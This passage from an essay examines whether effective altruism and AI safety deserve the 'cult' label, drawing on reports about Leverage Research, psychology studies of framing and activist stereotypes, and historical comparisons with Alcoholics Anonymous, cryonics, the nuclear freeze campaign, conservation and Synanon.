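Small groups inside the movement can therefore be much more controlling than the movement as a whole. The clearest example is Leverage Research, a San Francisco organisation with close ties to early effective altruists. In 2021 Zoe Curzi, a former employee, published an account of intense psychological sessions among colleagues who often lived together. The Centre for Effective Altruism now lists its dealings with Leverage among its mistakes. *The sad decline of effective altruism*, by an early supporter of Giving What We Can,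 describes the movement as "entangled with cults", which is more accurate than calling the whole movement a cult.

The New Atlantis' *Shouldn’t charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?* lists group houses and polyamory alongside the movement's castles and says it is hard not to think "cult". Polyamory among consenting adults isn't evidence of control. Reports of abuse are more serious. In Alter's *Effective Altruism Promises to Do Good Better* (2023), seven women told *Time* that they had experienced harassment, coercion or sexual assault within the community. Such abuse also occurs in universities and film studios, which people don't usually call cults. Evidence that women could not complain without losing their work and friends would bring EA closer to Lalich's description.

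Deceptive recruitment is another common sign of a controlling group. Techdirt quotes the researcher Mollie Gleiberman, who argues that influential effective altruists deliberately talked to newcomers about global poverty and discussed existential risk only among insiders. If so, some people gave their time to a movement whose real priorities they did not know. The tactic would be much harder to use now that newspapers report those priorities on their front pages.

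### How effective altruists answer

Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misunderstand them, and that effective altruists could explain themselves better. He sees the attention as an opportunity. Shanil Wijesinghe, who attended the movement's October conference in New York, said members share values rather than an identity, and interpret those values differently.

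Sjir Hoeijmakers, the head of Giving What We Can, thinks it is good that EA has no leader or spokesperson, though he admits that "sometimes the story doesn't get told". The lack of a leader is a fair answer to the claim that everyone obeys a guru. But it also means that nobody is clearly responsible for dealing with a group like Leverage, whereas a church with bishops can remove a priest.

Robinson also objects to treating EA and AI safety as the same thing. He told AFP that for many years global health has received much more of the movement's money than AI. That may be true of all the donations effective altruists have influenced, but it wasn't true of Coefficient Giving's grants in 2025, when existential risk received more than three times as much as global health.

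Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher at the conference, said he had found the emphasis on AI "a little bit off-putting" when it began, but now believes he was wrong. A critic could call this conversion, and a supporter could say he changed his mind because the evidence changed. We can't tell from his account which it was, and using the word "cult" encourages listeners to assume conversion before they have heard his reasons.

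### What a label does to a listener's judgement

The psychologist Jeffrey Pfeifer tested this kind of prejudgement in *The Psychological Framing of Cults* (1992). His participants read about a young man who joins a group and is indoctrinated. The process was the same in every version, but the group was the Unification Church (the "Moonies"), the Marines or a Catholic seminary. Participants judged the indoctrination more harshly when the group was the Moonies.

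They weren't necessarily irrational, since a reader might know that the Marines release recruits at the end of a contract, and might have heard bad things about the Moonies that Pfeifer left out. But the experiment shows that people infer a lot from a group's name. A description of an AI safety fellowship, with its long hours, shared housing and talk of saving the world, could sound like a start-up or a sect depending on who introduced it.

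Paul Olson studied the word "cult" in *The public perception of "cults" and "new religious movements"* (2006). In 2004 he asked about 2,400 randomly chosen Nebraskans how comfortable they would be if a neighbour joined various kinds of group. According to Thomson (2024), more than 80% would have been uncomfortable if the neighbour joined a cult, compared with 6.1% if the neighbour joined a new Christian church.

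That gap is enormous, but it reflects more than the effect of the word "cult". In a mostly Christian population, "Christian church" implies that the neighbour shares most people's religion, while "cult" suggests that he does not. "New religious movement" is a fairer comparison, because it could describe the same group as "cult" without the insult. Even then, some respondents would have imagined a different group for "cult", and been right to worry more about it.

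The word "cult" also suggests that members believe what they do because they were brainwashed. Richardson cites a poll of 1,000 New York residents in which 43% agreed that someone must be brainwashed to leave organised religion for a cult. A person who thinks this has no reason to listen to a member's arguments, since they will see them as symptoms of brainwashing. Robbins notes in *Constructing cultist mind control* that the connotations of terms such as "brainwashing" stigmatise a group regardless of what anyone has shown about it. Calling AI safety a cult could therefore damage its credibility even among people who have never heard of TESCREAL.

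Activists can lose influence without anyone calling them a cult. In *The ironic impact of activists*, Bashir, Lockwood and colleagues (2013) asked 228 Americans to describe typical feminists and environmentalists. Many answers were hostile, such as "man-hating" and "tree-hugger". In a second study, 62 students were less interested in befriending activists who held protest rallies than in befriending those who raised money or organised social events.

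A third study came closest to the situation of an AI safety advocate. Bashir and colleagues gave 140 Americans the same article about climate change but varied the description of its author. Readers were less inclined to behave in environmentally friendly ways, such as recycling, when the author was described as a stereotypical activist who held rallies outside laboratories. The samples were small, and the study measured what people said they intended to do rather than what they did, but the result suggests that pictures of Yudkowsky outside OpenAI's offices could make some readers less receptive to what he says.

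Extremists might also make people think better of a movement's other members. Radicals can raise or lower support for moderates, which sociologists call a radical flank effect. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants who read about a moderate group supported it more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, such as destroying property. A radical agenda alone did not have this effect.

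The explanation was contrast: the moderates were the same in every version, but they seemed less extreme beside radicals who broke things, and participants identified with them more. These experiments are not a reliable guide to whether the Zizians have made MIRI look reasonable, because participants were shown the moderates and radicals as separate groups, and a newspaper reader may never learn that MIRI and the Zizians are separate.

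Cathell's phrase "AI doomsday death cult" puts the killings and fear of AI under a single label. Someone who learns of both from that headline knows of no other people who fear AI to contrast the Zizians with.

### Four movements that faced such charges

Experiments that last minutes can't show how a reputation forms, which can take decades, but some older movements have faced similar accusations for long enough to show what happened next. Of the four below, only Alcoholics Anonymous (AA) was accused mainly of being a cult. Critics have sometimes called cryonics a cult, but scientists rejected it mainly as bad science. Opponents of the nuclear freeze campaign accused it of serving Moscow, and critics of American conservation have pointed to its founders' support for eugenics.

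**Alcoholics Anonymous.** In 1963, *Harper's* published an article by the psychologist Arthur Cain titled "Alcoholics Anonymous: Cult or Cure?" He complained of dogma and of members who had exchanged dependence on drink for dependence on AA. His criticism had some basis. AA grew out of the Oxford Group, an evangelical movement with a controversial leader, and it asks members to admit that they are powerless, confess their faults and rely on a higher power.

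Bill Wilson, co-founder of Alcoholics Anonymous (AA), responded to critics in AA's magazine with an article called "Our Critics Can Be Our Benefactors", which urged members to learn from criticism. AA had already adopted rules in 1950 that made it hard for anyone to take over. Under these rules, its groups refuse outside money and take no side in public controversies, and its leaders do not govern.

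*Alcoholics Anonymous and other 12-step programs for alcohol use disorder* (Kelly, Humphreys and Ferri, 2020) reviewed 27 studies of whether these programmes work, with 10,565 participants. In the trials of standardised programmes that steered people towards AA, about 42% of participants were abstinent a year later, compared with 35% of those who had other treatments, such as cognitive behavioural therapy. The trials tested professional programmes more than AA meetings alone. They also don't rule out that some AA groups are controlling, since a controlling group might still help people stay sober. But the findings gave doctors a reason to recommend AA whatever they thought of its spiritual language.

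**Cryonics.** In 1982 the Society for Cryobiology, whose members study the effects of cold on living tissue, changed its rules so that it could refuse or expel anyone who practised cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them. Its members feared that cryonics would discredit their own work. They had good reason, because there had just been a scandal over a Californian cryonics society whose head had let several bodies thaw in a cemetery vault.

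Cryonicists continued with their own companies, magazines and research. Some of that research was respectable, but nobody has revived a frozen person, and only a few hundred people have had their bodies or brains stored. In 2018 the society called the practice "an act of speculation or hope, not science". Being excluded probably made it harder for cryonicists to find good scientists and therefore to improve their evidence. But the society was right that they could not do what they hoped to.

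In 1980 the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg called for a nuclear freeze, in which the United States and the Soviet Union would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 up to a million people marched in New York in support. That autumn President Reagan said that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating the freeze's honest supporters, and he later spoke of foreign agents. *Reader's Digest* had published an article blaming the KGB for the campaign.

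Organisers replied that the freeze would bind both countries, and they could point to supporters who were bishops and doctors. The FBI reported in 1983 that the Soviets had tried to influence the peace movement but did not control it. Despite the accusation, voters approved the idea in most of the states that held referendums, and the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983. But the two governments never agreed to a freeze, Reagan easily won re-election in 1984, and the campaign soon faded.

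This is the closest parallel to the White House's campaign against effective altruists. Reagan also portrayed a popular demand for restraint as the work of a hidden group that would help a foreign rival. He distinguished the manipulators from the sincere majority, as Sankar's readers might distinguish effective altruist donors from frightened parents.

The accusation of racism was true of some very important figures in American conservation. Madison Grant helped found the Save the Redwoods League in 1918, two years after he published *The Passing of the Great Race*, a racist book that the Nazis admired. David Starr Jordan, an early director of the Sierra Club, was a leading eugenicist. For most of the twentieth century, conservation groups said little about this. In 2020 the Sierra Club publicly acknowledged its founders' racism, and some of its directors objected to how the statement treated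 John Muir, the club's first president.

None of this stopped Americans from supporting national parks, but it did more harm to environmentalists' alliances. In 1990 activists from communities of colour wrote to the country's largest environmental organisations, accusing them of hiring few people of colour and neglecting pollution in those communities. Dorceta Taylor (2014), in *The State of Diversity in Environmental Organizations*, found that people of colour still made up no more than about 16% of staff at the groups she studied.

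That quarrel resembles the one between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. But the activists of 1990 were complaining about what the organisations were doing at the time, not about Madison Grant, and an apology for his book would not have fixed problems such as polluted drinking water.

### Why some of them recovered

The table compares the accusations with what outsiders could find out for themselves.

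| Movement | How accurate was the main accusation? | Could outsiders check the benefits? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcoholics Anonymous | Partly: members can become dependent on it, but no leader controls them | Yes, by counting who stays sober | Wide acceptance by doctors |
| Cryonics | Largely: revival remains unproven | No | Still on the fringe |
| Nuclear freeze | Largely false | No, because nobody can observe a war that a freeze would have prevented | Popular, then faded without a freeze |
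| Conservation | True of several founders | Yes, by visiting a protected forest | Lasting public support, weaker alliances |

The third column fits the results better than the accuracy of the accusation does. AA and conservation offered something that people could judge without trusting the movement, while the other two movements asked people to take more on trust. Accuracy fits poorly because conservation kept the public's support despite having some of the worst founders, and the freeze campaign faded although the charge against it was mostly false.

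On this reading, AI safety is in an awkward position because its greatest success would be preventing a catastrophe, which is hard to check. Its smaller successes are easier to check. For example, an outside engineer can confirm that a safeguard stopped an AI agent from breaking into a computer, much as a doctor can count sober patients.

Four hand-picked cases can't establish this, however. Suppose someone compares two movements that recovered with two that did not, on ten yes-or-no features unrelated to recovery. If each feature is as likely to be present as absent in any movement, it has a one-in-eight chance of separating the two pairs perfectly, and the chance that at least one of the ten will do so is about 74%. Age, for example, separates these four movements as well as checkable benefits do, since AA and conservation are older than the other two.

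The choice of cases also favours movements that people remember kindly. Synanon, a Californian drug rehabilitation programme, would have made a less comforting comparison. Charles Dederich, a former member of Alcoholics Anonymous, founded it in 1958, and it won praise for helping addicts whom others had given up on. He later pressed members to shave their heads, have vasectomies and exchange spouses. In 1978 two members put a rattlesnake in the letterbox of a lawyer who had sued the group, and the lawyer barely survived the bite. Reporters had been right to call Synanon a cult, but its early success with addicts had made them easier to ignore.
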